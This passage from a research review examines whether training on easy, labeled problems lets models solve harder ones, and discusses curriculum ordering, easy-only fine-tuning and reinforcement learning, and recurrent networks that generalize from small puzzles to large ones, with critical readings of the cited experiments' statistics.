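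These runs are successful examples of easy-only training in form, but their success may not carry over to problems that experts often label wrongly, where a developer might also consider discarding the hard labels. Wu and colleagues scrambled labels at random, so an unusual photograph of a wolf was no more likely to lose its correct label than an ordinary one, and the remaining clean images could still include many that were hard to recognize. Human errors, however, are concentrated on hard problems, so discarding all the unreliable labels could leave no hard problems in the training data.

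Selection and ordering can also be separated in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) examines three curricula in which performance peaked early and then fell as the hardest text came in. A model trained only on the text used before the peak, in shuffled order, did better than one trained on all the text in random order, so leaving out the hardest text helped. The original ordered runs did better still, although the comparison may favor them because the researchers chose these three curricula for their early peaks.

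The benefit of ordering in pretraining may also shrink as models get larger. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares three text orderings with random order in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, and one of the three in a model of 1 billion parameters. Ordering made the later part of training more stable, mostly in the smaller models. Leading language models are far larger than any of these.

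### Fine-tuning language models in different orders

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, took three already trained language models and fine-tuned them on 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They sorted the problems by each of ten measures of difficulty, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and tested each model on 512 problems from each of five sets. The results for one measure, the number of reasoning steps, show how much the best order varied. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

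| Model | Test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | GSM8K | 53.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | MATH | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 62.5 | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 18.6 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

Starting with the longest solutions was best on GSM8K for all three models. On the harder MATH problems, starting with the shortest helped two models and hurt the third. Jia and colleagues conclude that ordering matters but no order is best everywhere.

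Some of this variation is probably chance. A score near 20 percent on 512 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If 20 orderings were equally good and each was measured with an independent error of that size, the average gap between the best and the worst would be 6.7 points. The actual gap among Gemma's 20 orderings on MATH was 6.6 points. This comparison is rough, because using the same questions for every ordering would shrink the expected gap and differences between training runs would widen it.

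The shuffled baseline is another source of uncertainty. On MATH, 17 of Gemma's 20 orderings beat it, including both directions of most measures, while none of Mistral's 20 did. Sorting in either direction might help Gemma and hurt Mistral, but the counts would look the same if Gemma's baseline happened to come out low and Mistral's high.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Free-Recipe Limit* that the gap between the best and worst results in a search grows with the number of options, even if all the options are equally good. Their 761 fine-tuning runs varied the order of mathematical topics, such as algebra before combinatorics, rather than the order of difficulty. They scored each order by the sum of the model's accuracies on the two topics. Of six pairs of topics, algebra and combinatorics showed the largest effect, a 6.2-point advantage for starting with combinatorics. They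 repeated the whole procedure twice and found a 1.0-point advantage for starting with algebra the first time and a 1.5-point advantage for starting with combinatorics the second.

The effect also depended on when they measured it. During a single run, the difference between the two orders of algebra and combinatorics swung from about 11 points in one direction to nearly 12 in the other, then settled close to zero. All four pairs that Chen and colleagues tracked this way changed sign at least once. Changing the training budget had a similar effect. Going from one pass through the data to three, with a learning rate three times as high, reversed the sign for four of the six pairs. (The smaller budget was a poor test, since it left models below their untrained scores on three of the four topics.)

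Chen and colleagues argue that studies of ordering disagree because each reports a single point on such a curve. Their evidence is about topics, so applying it to difficulty is an extrapolation, but the image classifiers also benefited from a curriculum only at some budgets. The number of labels had a more consistent effect. Doubling a topic's training problems from 311 to 622 raised accuracy on that topic in all four cases, by 4.6 points on average.

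### Ordering in reinforcement learning

Difficulty has a more direct effect in the kind of reinforcement learning now common for mathematics. In GRPO, for example, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them against the correct answer, and training makes the better answers more likely relative to the worse ones. When every answer is wrong, there is little to compare, so the model learns almost nothing even if the label is correct. This is one reason to delay hard problems until the model can sometimes solve them.

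Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, compared ordinary GRPO with a fixed easy-to-hard order, using a small language model on GSM8K and three random seeds. Average accuracy was 64.4 percent with ordinary GRPO and 65.2 percent with the fixed order. The fixed order scored higher with every seed, but the average difference was only about ten of the 1,319 test questions. Both figures are the best test scores seen during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

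A staged schedule that kept updating its estimates of difficulty did a little better. It began with problems that the model solved in five to seven of eight attempts, then moved on to those it solved in two to four. Accuracy reached 65.9 percent in this second stage, but a further 100 updates on problems solved in one to three attempts reduced it to 64.1 percent. This schedule, too, left out the hardest problems, those that the model never solved.

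In the fixed-order runs, Li and colleagues tested the model after 5,500 steps on the next 500 problems in the sequence, which it had not yet reached. Its success rate on these problems had risen from 40 percent before training to 56 percent. They present this as a sign that the original difficulty ranking had become outdated. The rise of about 16 points is also a transfer effect, because the model had so far trained only on problems on which its initial success rate was higher.

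Both effects can be calculated more systematically from the results in Mordig, Opedal and colleagues' *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026). They generated reasoning problems of controlled size, trained models on the smaller ones, and tested them on larger ones. One type is a word problem that requires a chain of 1 to 5 arithmetic steps in training and up to 18 in testing. Another requires adding up the parts of a whole, 2 to 10 in training and up to 19 in testing. Some models received the training problems in order of size and others in shuffled order.

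Neither version includes labels for problems as large as those in the test, so this study tests ordering only within easy-only training. "Hard" here means large, and a person with enough time could check every answer. The table gives GRPO results on the largest test problems, as percentages. The transfer effects are based on the shuffled scores.

| Problem and model | Untrained | Shuffled | Easy to hard | Order effect | Transfer effect |
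|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11+ steps, Llama3.2-1B | 3 | 27 | 28 | +1 | +24 |
| 11+ steps, Llama3.2-3B | 44 | 87 | 87 | 0 | +43 |
| 11+ steps, Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 | +2 | +8 |
| 11+ steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 | +1 | +6 |
| 16+ parts, Llama3.2-1B | 0 | 53 | 52 | −1 | +53 |
| 16+ parts, Llama3.2-3B | 10 | 87 | 85 | −2 | +77 |
| 16+ parts, Qwen3-0.6B | 51 | 59 | 58 | −1 | +8 |

The order of the training problems made almost no difference, but training on small problems sometimes greatly improved performance on large ones. The reward also depended on the format of the answer, so a model might gain just by learning to format its answers correctly. Better formatting cannot explain much of the 77-point rise, because the same model already solved 97 percent of the smallest parts-of-a-whole problems before training.

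The training method mattered much more than the order. When Mordig and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked solutions instead, performance on larger problems sometimes fell below the untrained baseline, whichever order they used. They used models with at most 9 billion parameters and did not test whether models reach the same accuracy sooner with a curriculum.

### Ordering gains as evidence of shared structure

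Curriculum results are somewhat relevant to hard problems that have no labels. If practice on easy problems helps a model learn hard ones, the two may share structure, such as intermediate steps or relevant inputs. Easy-only training also depends on shared structure. A useful easy stage might also reduce the number of hard labels a developer needs, as it seems to have done for the network that Abbe and colleagues trained on the XOR of 30 bits.

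But an ordering gain is not strong evidence of shared structure, because it can arise in several other ways. A curriculum can speed up training without changing what the model eventually learns. It can keep mislabeled examples out of the early stages, or out of training altogether. It can also lead the model to a different solution, as it seems to have done with the shapes, but there the model still trained on labeled general shapes, which could correct that solution. Some gains don't require easy examples to come first. A small training set in random order helped the image classifiers at the shortest training budget, and starting with the longest solutions helped all three models in Jia and colleagues' GSM8K experiments.

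Finding no order effect is also only weak evidence that easy and hard problems lack shared structure. In Mordig and colleagues' experiments, small and large problems follow the same rules, and what models learned from the small ones often carried over to the large ones. Sorting may have added nothing because the shuffled data contained the same easy examples, and a model could learn the shared rules from them in any order.

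Even when an easy stage teaches something that hard problems require, it may not teach enough to solve them, as in the XOR example. A more informative experiment would keep the easy stage fixed and reduce the number of hard labels step by step, from the full set to none. If a model needed 1,000 hard labels after an easy stage and 10,000 without one, the easy stage would have saved 9,000 labels, which is valuable when hard labels are available but expensive. Performance with no hard labels would still have to be measured separately, because the first few hard labels can make an unusually large difference, as one did with the three-bit strings.

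## Experiments that fine-tune language models on easy labels only

Hase and colleagues took pretrained language models, trained them only on labeled easy questions, and tested them on hard ones. They mainly used Llama-2, Meta's open models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets. ARC has American school science questions for grades 3 to 8. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, from which they took high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry and biology. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems.

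Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty. Six are human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking a question requires, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is the probability that models of about 7 billion parameters assign to the correct answer. For each measure, they trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, leaving out any of medium difficulty.

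They fitted the models in three ways. The simplest was to put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They also trained linear probes, which are small classifiers that pick an answer from the model's internal activations without changing the model. Finally, they fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The probes and the QLoRA runs used only 160 labeled questions each, because the MMLU selection has just 603 college questions and they needed to keep most of those for testing.

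The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model with solved examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Easy training data | Hard test data | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86 to 106% |
| ARC, by expert rating | Lowest of three | Highest of three | 98% | 62 to 134% |
| ARC, by kind of thinking | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% | 80 to 120% |
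| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | 38 to 156% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21 to 165% |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19 to 139% |

SGR was usually between 70 and 100 percent for the other measures and methods too, although easy training looked less effective on GSM8K with QLoRA. On MMLU, SGR stayed near 100 percent for all three sizes of Llama-2. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, Hase (2024) took the MMLU result to suggest that easy labels would remain about as good as hard ones in such settings as models improve.

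The ARC result is the firmest. Accuracy on hard ARC questions differed by at most a few tenths of a point between easy, medium and hard training examples. The other three intervals are very wide. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but for hard MMLU and StrategyQA questions, their test of whether SGR differs from zero gives a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

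Even so, the model solved only 24 to 28 percent of the hard GSM8K problems, whatever the difficulty of the examples in its prompt.

### Dividing by a small gap

Those intervals are wide partly because SGR is a ratio. Suppose the untrained model scores 40 percent on hard questions, the easy-only model scores 47, and the model trained on hard labels scores 50. Easy training has gained 7 of a possible 10 points, so SGR is 70 percent. Now suppose a better prompt raises the untrained score to 48 while the other two scores stay the same. Easy training now loses 1 point and hard training gains 2, so SGR falls to −50 percent, even though the easy-only model still scores 47, 3 points below the model trained on hard labels.

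The untrained score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so when the gap is small, an error in that score can make both negative. If the untrained score were 51, SGR would be 400 percent, even though easy training would have made the model 4 points worse.

The gaps were fairly small for three of the four question sets. With examples of mixed difficulty in the prompt, Llama-2-70b improved from 86 to 92 percent on ARC, from 48 to 57 percent on MMLU, and from 62 to 73 percent on StrategyQA, counting questions of all difficulties. The hard part of StrategyQA has only 427 questions, so a score near 67 percent has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of that error, but the remaining error is large relative to a gap of about 10 points.

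Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of much easier training questions. They gave Llama-2-70b examples from ARC, then tested it on college questions from MMLU. SGR was 74 percent with 8th-grade examples and 57 percent with 3rd-grade ones. When the gap is small, a large drop in SGR can mean only a small drop in accuracy. If the gap on college questions was close to the 8.5 points on the whole MMLU selection, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, or nine of the 603 questions. That would fit Hase's description of college exam scores after 3rd-grade training as almost as good as after college training.

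High-school examples from MMLU itself had given 97 percent. The drop to 74 percent reflects a change in subject as well as difficulty, since ARC covers school science and the MMLU selection includes mathematics and computer science.

### When hard labels cost more or contain more errors

If easy labels are nearly as useful as hard ones and cost less, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to buy easy labels. Hase and colleagues tested this with linear probes trained on 10 to 320 questions, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same total cost, the easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

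In a similar test of label errors on MMLU, researchers mislabeled a share of the easy questions and twice that share of the hard ones. Easy data was the better choice once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong.

The assumption about errors is plausible. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts answer about 90 percent of MMLU questions correctly, and experts make many more mistakes on GPQA. Hase and colleagues give weaker support for the assumption about cost. They point out that the MMLU selection has 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, but those counts of existing questions may not reflect how much more it costs to write or label a college question.

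Both tests are useful only to someone who could obtain hard labels and is deciding whether to.

### Chess puzzles and language tasks

Burns and colleagues ran easy-only experiments in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and their results on chess puzzles were much less encouraging. They used GPT-4 family models of various sizes. The puzzles came from the chess website Lichess, which treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle and rates both on the Elo scale. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1200 has about a 1 percent chance of solving a puzzle rated 2000.

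The experiment fine-tuned models to predict the first move of the solution, using only puzzles rated below a cutoff that ranged from 800 to 1300. Each model trained on 50,000 puzzles, or 25,000 at the lowest cutoff. These models beat the untrained baseline on the test puzzles overall, but matched it or did slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or more. SGR on these hard puzzles was therefore about zero or negative, assuming that training on hard puzzles would have improved on the baseline at all.

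The easy labels helped with somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher, well above the training range, but they hurt performance on the hardest puzzles. An average over the whole test set would have hidden those losses. Burns and colleagues caution that a puzzle's rating applies to the whole sequence of moves, while the model had to give only the first. They also caution that puzzles that are easy for people may be hard for a model.

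For language tasks, one study defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently answers it correctly. It trained models on questions below various difficulty cutoffs, using the same number of correctly labeled questions each time, and tested them on questions of every difficulty. Accuracy was generally higher when the training set included harder questions, though large models trained on easy questions often still did well. Because the test mixed all difficulties, the results don't show how well these models did on the hard questions alone.

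Burns and colleagues got better results in a preliminary experiment. They asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier, converted many such comparisons into ratings, and trained on the easiest 30 or 50 percent. Generalization was very good, but they suggest that errors in the ratings might explain it. If the ratings are partly random, some hard questions and their labels end up in the "easy" training set.

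The chess experiments differ from those of Hase and colleagues in several ways that could each account for the disagreement:

| | Llama-2 experiments | Chess experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples | 8 or 10 in the prompt, or 160 | 25,000 or 50,000 |
| Gap in difficulty | Usually two school stages or a few reasoning steps | 700 Elo points or more |
| Task in pretraining | Mostly general text | Games by players rated 1800 or higher, in the same notation |
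| Result on hard items | SGR usually 70–100% | At or slightly below the untrained baseline |

The amount of training seems especially important. A QLoRA run made about 12 updates to the added weights, which leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged. Burns and colleagues report training their chess models for five passes through 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32, or nearly 8,000 updates. That many updates can fit a model closely to easy puzzles, and they did see their models shift toward doing well on easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones.

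The chess models had also already learned to continue games between good players, and the puzzles used the same format, so their performance before fine-tuning was probably close to the best they could do. Llama-2 had more to gain from seeing how to answer an exam question. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time. Putting ten easy chess puzzles in a prompt, or fine-tuning on 50,000 school science questions, would help separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of the subject.

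### What pretraining had already taught

Hase and colleagues think that training on easy examples elicits knowledge the model learned in pretraining and teaches it little that is new, because ten examples of 3rd-grade science cannot teach a model college physics. They suggest that a model may internally represent whether a statement is true in the same way for easy and hard statements. Training on easy questions would then teach it to answer according to that representation, which would improve its answers to hard questions too.

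The linear probes are good evidence for this. A probe for Llama-2-70b applies 16,384 weights to numbers the frozen model has already computed. It can learn which combination of those numbers indicates a correct answer, but not any physics. If a probe trained on high-school questions improves on college questions, the model already contained the information that distinguishes right from wrong college answers.

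Elicitation also changes what the hard-label ceiling means. If 160 easy questions are too few to teach a model new science, 160 hard ones probably are too. An SGR near 100 percent would then mean that easy and hard labels draw out existing knowledge about equally well. Tens of thousands of hard labels might teach the model something new and raise the ceiling far above what easy labels can reach. Hase and colleagues would have preferred more training data but did not have enough hard questions.

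Problems that people cannot label raise a further difficulty. On easy questions, a model that reports what is true and a model that reports what a well-informed person would believe give the same answers, so easy labels fit both models, just as the easy three-bit strings fit both XOR and OR. The two models give different answers on questions that well-informed people get wrong, but a test with reliable human answers has few of those.

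Some of the untrained scores make it plausible that the examples taught Llama-2 only the format of the task, such as choosing one of four options. On GSM8K as a whole, Llama-2-70b scored 5 percent with a prompt that asked for numbered steps and 56 percent with eight solved examples. It did not learn arithmetic from eight examples, so much of that gain must come from seeing how to lay out a solution. On StrategyQA, the untrained model gave its answer directly, while the solved examples in the main experiments included written reasoning. Eight examples brought accuracy to 70 percent without reasoning and 73 percent with it.

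Hase and colleagues tested the objection using questions with the right format but almost no content. One asks which is usually yellow: cheese, an apple, a carrot or bread. They put these in the prompts for MMLU and StrategyQA and compared the results with those from real questions, both easy and hard. Accuracy on hard test questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, although every prompt had the same format. In three of four comparisons, the best set of examples was significantly better than the others. Hase and colleagues conclude that format alone does not explain their results.

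Their test shows that content matters, but it leaves open how much of SGR comes from format. Picking the best set after seeing the scores also makes the differences look more significant than they are. In the invented example, suppose the untrained model scores 40 percent, the easy-only model 47 and the ceiling 50, and trivial questions about cheese would bring the model to 46. SGR is 70 percent when measured from the untrained baseline, but only 25 percent from the score with the trivial questions, because easy training then closes 1 point of a 4-point gap.

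Easy training can also teach a model to follow a written rule. *MetaLint* (2025) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that learned to find violations of good practice in computer code. The 50,000 easy training examples covered practices that an automatic checker can detect, and the test covered harder ones that people had selected by hand. Each prompt described the practice to look for. When the researchers trained on the same examples but replaced every description with a general request to find problems, the model scored zero on the hard practices. The scoring required a match with the specific kind of problem, which may have made zero more likely. Even so, the easy data was useless without the descriptions. The model probably learned to apply a description, and the test prompt supplied one for each hard practice.

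### Fine-tuning newer models

The 2024 findings hold only partly for newer models. Training on easy labels still helps with problems somewhat harder than the training set, but it helps less as the problems get harder, and a model that already answers well without task training has less room to improve.

The broadest test is by Kordi and colleagues, who divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins by model difficulty. They fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighboring bins. On MMLU-Pro, the largest benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next few bins but got rapidly worse from about the middle of the range. When training and test questions were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below the untrained baseline,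 as it had on the hardest chess puzzles.

Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to Hase and colleagues, and also to Sun and colleagues, whose method adds unlabeled hard questions. They give several reasons earlier work might have been too optimistic. With only two or three levels of difficulty, the easy and hard sets can be similar in difficulty. Human ratings can also put questions that are hard for models into the easy set. For example, a 3rd-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question is in the hardest tenth for models, while an 8th-grade question about the effects of dams is in the easiest tenth.

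That second reason is weaker when the aim is to simulate a lack of human labels, since people could label the question about the ball even if models do badly on it. A training set that is easy for people but varied in difficulty for models may be one of the advantages of human supervision, and Kordi and colleagues' bins remove it by design.

The two studies also report different quantities. Hase and colleagues report SGR, while Kordi and colleagues report the change from the untrained baseline. On ARC, Hase and colleagues found an SGR close to 100 percent, and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain. These results are compatible because training on hard bins also brought almost no gain on ARC in the newer study, and easy labels can match hard labels when neither improves the model much.

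One likely cause is that Kordi and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which developers had already trained to answer questions. Such models would already have much of the ability that a few examples drew out of Llama-2. Further fine-tuning can even make them worse. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model score significantly lower than it had before fine-tuning, so Kordi and colleagues replaced those solutions with correct ones that the models had written themselves. Some of the drops elsewhere may have a similar cause. But general damage from fine-tuning would not explain why the results got worse as the gap in difficulty grew.

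None of this repeats the 2024 comparison exactly, because Kordi and colleagues did not use human difficulty to form their training sets, and their largest model, though newer, is much smaller than Llama-2-70b. Hase's expectation that easy labels would remain nearly as good as hard ones may still be right for small differences in human difficulty, but it looks doubtful for large gaps in model difficulty.

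### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

In reinforcement learning, easy problems can fail to help because they give the model nothing to learn from. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, ranked GSM8K's training problems by how often a model solved them before training, then used GRPO to train one copy of the model on the easiest tenth and another on the hardest tenth. The table gives the gain on the full GSM8K test in percentage points and the share of training steps with a learning signal, meaning that some of the model's attempts at a problem succeeded and others failed.

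| Model | Gain, easiest tenth | Gain, hardest tenth | Steps with a signal, easiest | Steps with a signal, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 34.2 | 4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 39.4 | 8% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 40.3 | 21% | 55% |

Training on the easiest problems gave Qwen3-4B about a tenth of the gain it got from the hardest, but gave Llama-3.1-8B, which began with much lower accuracy, about nine-tenths. Llama still had both successes and failures on its easy problems, whereas the other three models soon solved theirs every time. The poor results for easy data are therefore better evidence of how GRPO learns than of whether skills carry over to harder problems.

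Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder questions from the 2025 AIME exam, with eight attempts at each. The model solved five before training, five after training on the easiest problems, and six after training on the hardest. A difference of one question is too small to support their conclusion that only training on hard problems helps with such questions.

Larger gains are possible when problems are easy by an outside measure but not yet easy for the model. *OMEGA* (2025) generated mathematics problems at graded levels of complexity and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2. The levels were set so that the model initially solved fewer than half of the training problems. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training levels and by 53 points on more complex puzzles. On geometry, it rose by 31 and 8 points.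 In general, gains were strong at level 3 and leveled off as complexity increased. The paper suggests that the model may have been trained on less geometry in pretraining, which would fit the elicitation account, but it does not test this.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tasks such as planning, where a model might train on three-step plans and be tested on five-step ones. Training on easy cases improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO did best. This may partly explain why Kordi and colleagues, who used only supervised fine-tuning, found so little transfer.

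Other results with reinforcement learning are negative. In *Learning from Less* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained on easy counting problems did well on those but failed on harder ones, while training on a mixture of difficulties gave steady results across the range. On graph problems, neither kind of training helped with the medium and hard cases, though the researchers attribute this largely to a limit on answer length. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) counts how many problems a model can solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems lowered that number, while training on hard ones raised it. A model can thus become more reliable on problems it already solves but lose its occasional successes on others, which may be the only successes it had on hard problems.

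The best result for very easy data comes from on-policy distillation, a method that does not use correct answers. A student model writes a solution, and a teacher model gives feedback on every token, or piece of text. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that training the student only on GSM8K problems produced more than 80 percent of the gain from training it on a broad collection of mathematics problems. The tests included recent AIME exams and other competition problems far harder than anything in GSM8K.

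Problems that the student could already solve were useful too. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 41.4 percent on six benchmarks after training on unfiltered problems, and it averaged the same when trained only on problems it solved in all four attempts. With GRPO, the student would learn nothing from such problems, but the teacher's feedback still differs from token to token, so the student can learn the teacher's way of reasoning from them.

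But each teacher already had the skills that its student was learning. Most of the teachers had gone through reinforcement learning, often on mathematics, so hard labels may have reached the student indirectly. Li, Kong and colleagues show that easy questions are enough to pass on an ability that another model already has. A developer with neither such a model nor labels for hard problems would need another source for that ability.

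## Experiments that train from scratch on small problems and test on large ones

Llama-2's success on college questions after training on easy ones probably owed a lot to pretraining. Researchers can rule out that explanation by starting with a randomly initialized network and training it only on small instances of a puzzle. If it then solves large instances, the ability must come from the small ones and the network's design. Most of these studies also define difficulty exactly, as the size of the problem, such as the length of a string or the width of a maze. A short program can supply the correct answer at any size.

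These networks have no pretraining, so their accuracy before training is practically zero. Guessing a 40-bit answer at random would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. The transfer effect is therefore their accuracy on large problems after training on small ones.

### Strings, mazes and chess puzzles

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used three tasks. The first was prefix sums, where each bit of the answer is the XOR of all the input bits up to that position, so the input 1011 gives 1101. They trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits. In the second task, networks learned to mark the shortest path through 50,000 mazes of size 9×9, then had to mark it in 13×13 mazes with every pixel correct. The third task was to find the best move in chess puzzles from Lichess. They trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below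 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above that.

The experiments compared two kinds of network, both built as a stack of four-layer blocks. In the feed-forward network, each block has its own weights. In the recurrent network, all the blocks share one set of weights, so the network is a single block that runs many times. After training, researchers can run that block for more passes without adding weights.

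With the same number of passes as in training, the recurrent networks got 25 to 35 percent of the 40-bit strings completely right, compared with 22 to 25 percent for feed-forward networks of equal depth. With extra passes, the recurrent networks solved more than 90 percent of longer strings. Much deeper feed-forward networks, with 132 to 528 layers, reached at most 53 percent on 40-bit strings and 27 percent on 44-bit ones. Recurrent networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70 percent with five more passes. Extra passes helped only modestly on chess.

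When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the larger problems, each solved more than 99 percent of unseen strings and more than 97 percent of unseen mazes. The two designs differed far more in how well they transferred from small problems to large ones. The feed-forward networks could evidently represent the solutions to larger problems, but they did not learn them from small examples.

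### How one block can solve larger problems

A recurrent network of this kind has three parts. An encoder *p* turns the input *x* into a list of numbers for each position, a block *r* updates those numbers *m* times, and an output layer *h* converts the result into an answer:

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

For prefix sums, one rule is enough. Each output bit is the XOR of the previous output bit and the current input bit. Suppose, to simplify, that each pass settles one more position of the input 1011:

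1. The first output is 1, the same as the first input.
2. The second is 1 XOR 0 = 1.
3. The third is 1 XOR 1 = 0.
4. The fourth is 0 XOR 1 = 1.

An eight-bit string needs four more passes than a four-bit string, but no new rule. In a feed-forward network, the fifth block would have its own weights, and training on four-bit strings would not train those weights to carry out a fifth step.

The outputs of the real networks developed in a similar way. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the output after each pass on a 40-bit string and found that the early bits settled first and the last bits settled only after 11 passes. That is between three and four positions per pass, which is consistent with a block of four layers that each carry information one position along the string.

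The training data covers every case of the rule, because there are only four combinations of previous output and current input, and random 32-bit strings contain all of them many times. The labels also include the running result at every position. The easy three-bit strings, by contrast, left out the cases that distinguish XOR from OR.

### Running the block for longer

The 2021 networks' answers got worse beyond a certain number of passes, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes. The first, "recall", feeds the original problem into the block again at every pass, so the network cannot lose it. In the second, "progressive loss", the network runs for a random number of passes during training and is then trained to reach the correct answer from that point after a further random number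 of passes. It therefore can't rely on behavior specific to, say, the fifth pass.

The networks trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, with at most 30 passes. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at each network's best number of passes.

| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes | Next 100,000 chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
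| Feed-forward | 27 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 61 |
| Recurrent | 95 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 79 |
| Recurrent with recall | >99 | 96 | >99 | 83 | 82 |
| Recurrent with recall and progressive loss | >99 | 97 | >99 | 97 | 83 |

Recall made the largest difference on strings and mazes. Progressive loss made the maze results more reliable and cut the number of passes needed for 512-bit strings from 466 to 237. Information can travel only about 150 positions in the 30 passes used in training, so the network had to repeat its procedure many more times than it did in training to solve these strings. With 2,000 passes, it solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and its solutions to 20 of the others had a single wrong pixel.

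Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the networks could recover from errors. After 50 passes on one maze, they replaced the network's internal state with that from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze in at least 97 percent of cases, while networks without recall never did. Recovery matters in a procedure with thousands of steps because small errors would otherwise accumulate.

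The researchers trained without labels for large problems and chose which saved version of each network to test by its accuracy on held-out small ones. But they justified the prefix-sum network's width and its 30 training passes by accuracy on 512-bit strings. Their averages also leave out networks that solved less than 99 percent of the training problems, including about half of the chess networks.

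One side experiment shows how hard it is to predict success on large mazes from success on smaller ones. A variant that penalized slow solutions solved more than 99 percent of the training mazes and 93.8 percent of 33×33 mazes, but no 59×59 mazes. Someone with labels only up to 33×33 would have had little reason to expect that failure.

The chess results are weaker evidence for a rule that works at every level of difficulty. The test puzzles were the next 100,000 in order of difficulty, so they were only slightly harder than the training puzzles, and accuracy appeared to reach a ceiling on much harder ones. Each network also had to learn from the training puzzles how the pieces move, so much of what transferred may be basic chess knowledge, which the pretrained models of Burns and colleagues already had.

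### Transformers and multiplication

Reusing the same network for every step is not enough to ensure that a model can solve larger problems. A language model applies the same transformer to produce each new token, and writing out its working lets it take more steps on a longer problem. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this was enough for GPT-3 to learn long multiplication. GPT-3 was already pretrained, so the experiment was not from scratch, but they fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million products of numbers with up to four digits. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the trained sizes and fell sharply on larger ones. Neither training on worked solutions nor continuing for 60 passes through the data fixed this.

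GPT-3 also seemed to get some larger products right without following the method. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the worked examples, 82.3 percent of its correct answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues think the model was matching patterns from training, possibly including products that appeared in its pretraining data.

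They also give a theoretical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and errors are never corrected, the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 percent error rate, the chance is 82 percent for 20 steps and 13 percent for 200. The formal result also covers step-by-step solvers that occasionally recover from errors, as long as recovery is rare. The maze networks with recall can escape it because they recover more often.

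GPT-3 is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about what current models can multiply. But small transformers trained from scratch in newer experiments show a similar weakness. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) compares several designs on strings longer than those in training. On the XOR of a whole string, two older recurrent designs scored 100 percent, while three types of ordinary transformer scored about 50 percent, which is chance. But on a task that comes down to comparing the first and last symbols, one type of transformer scored 82 to 97 percent, compared with 63 to 86 percent for a simple recurrent network.

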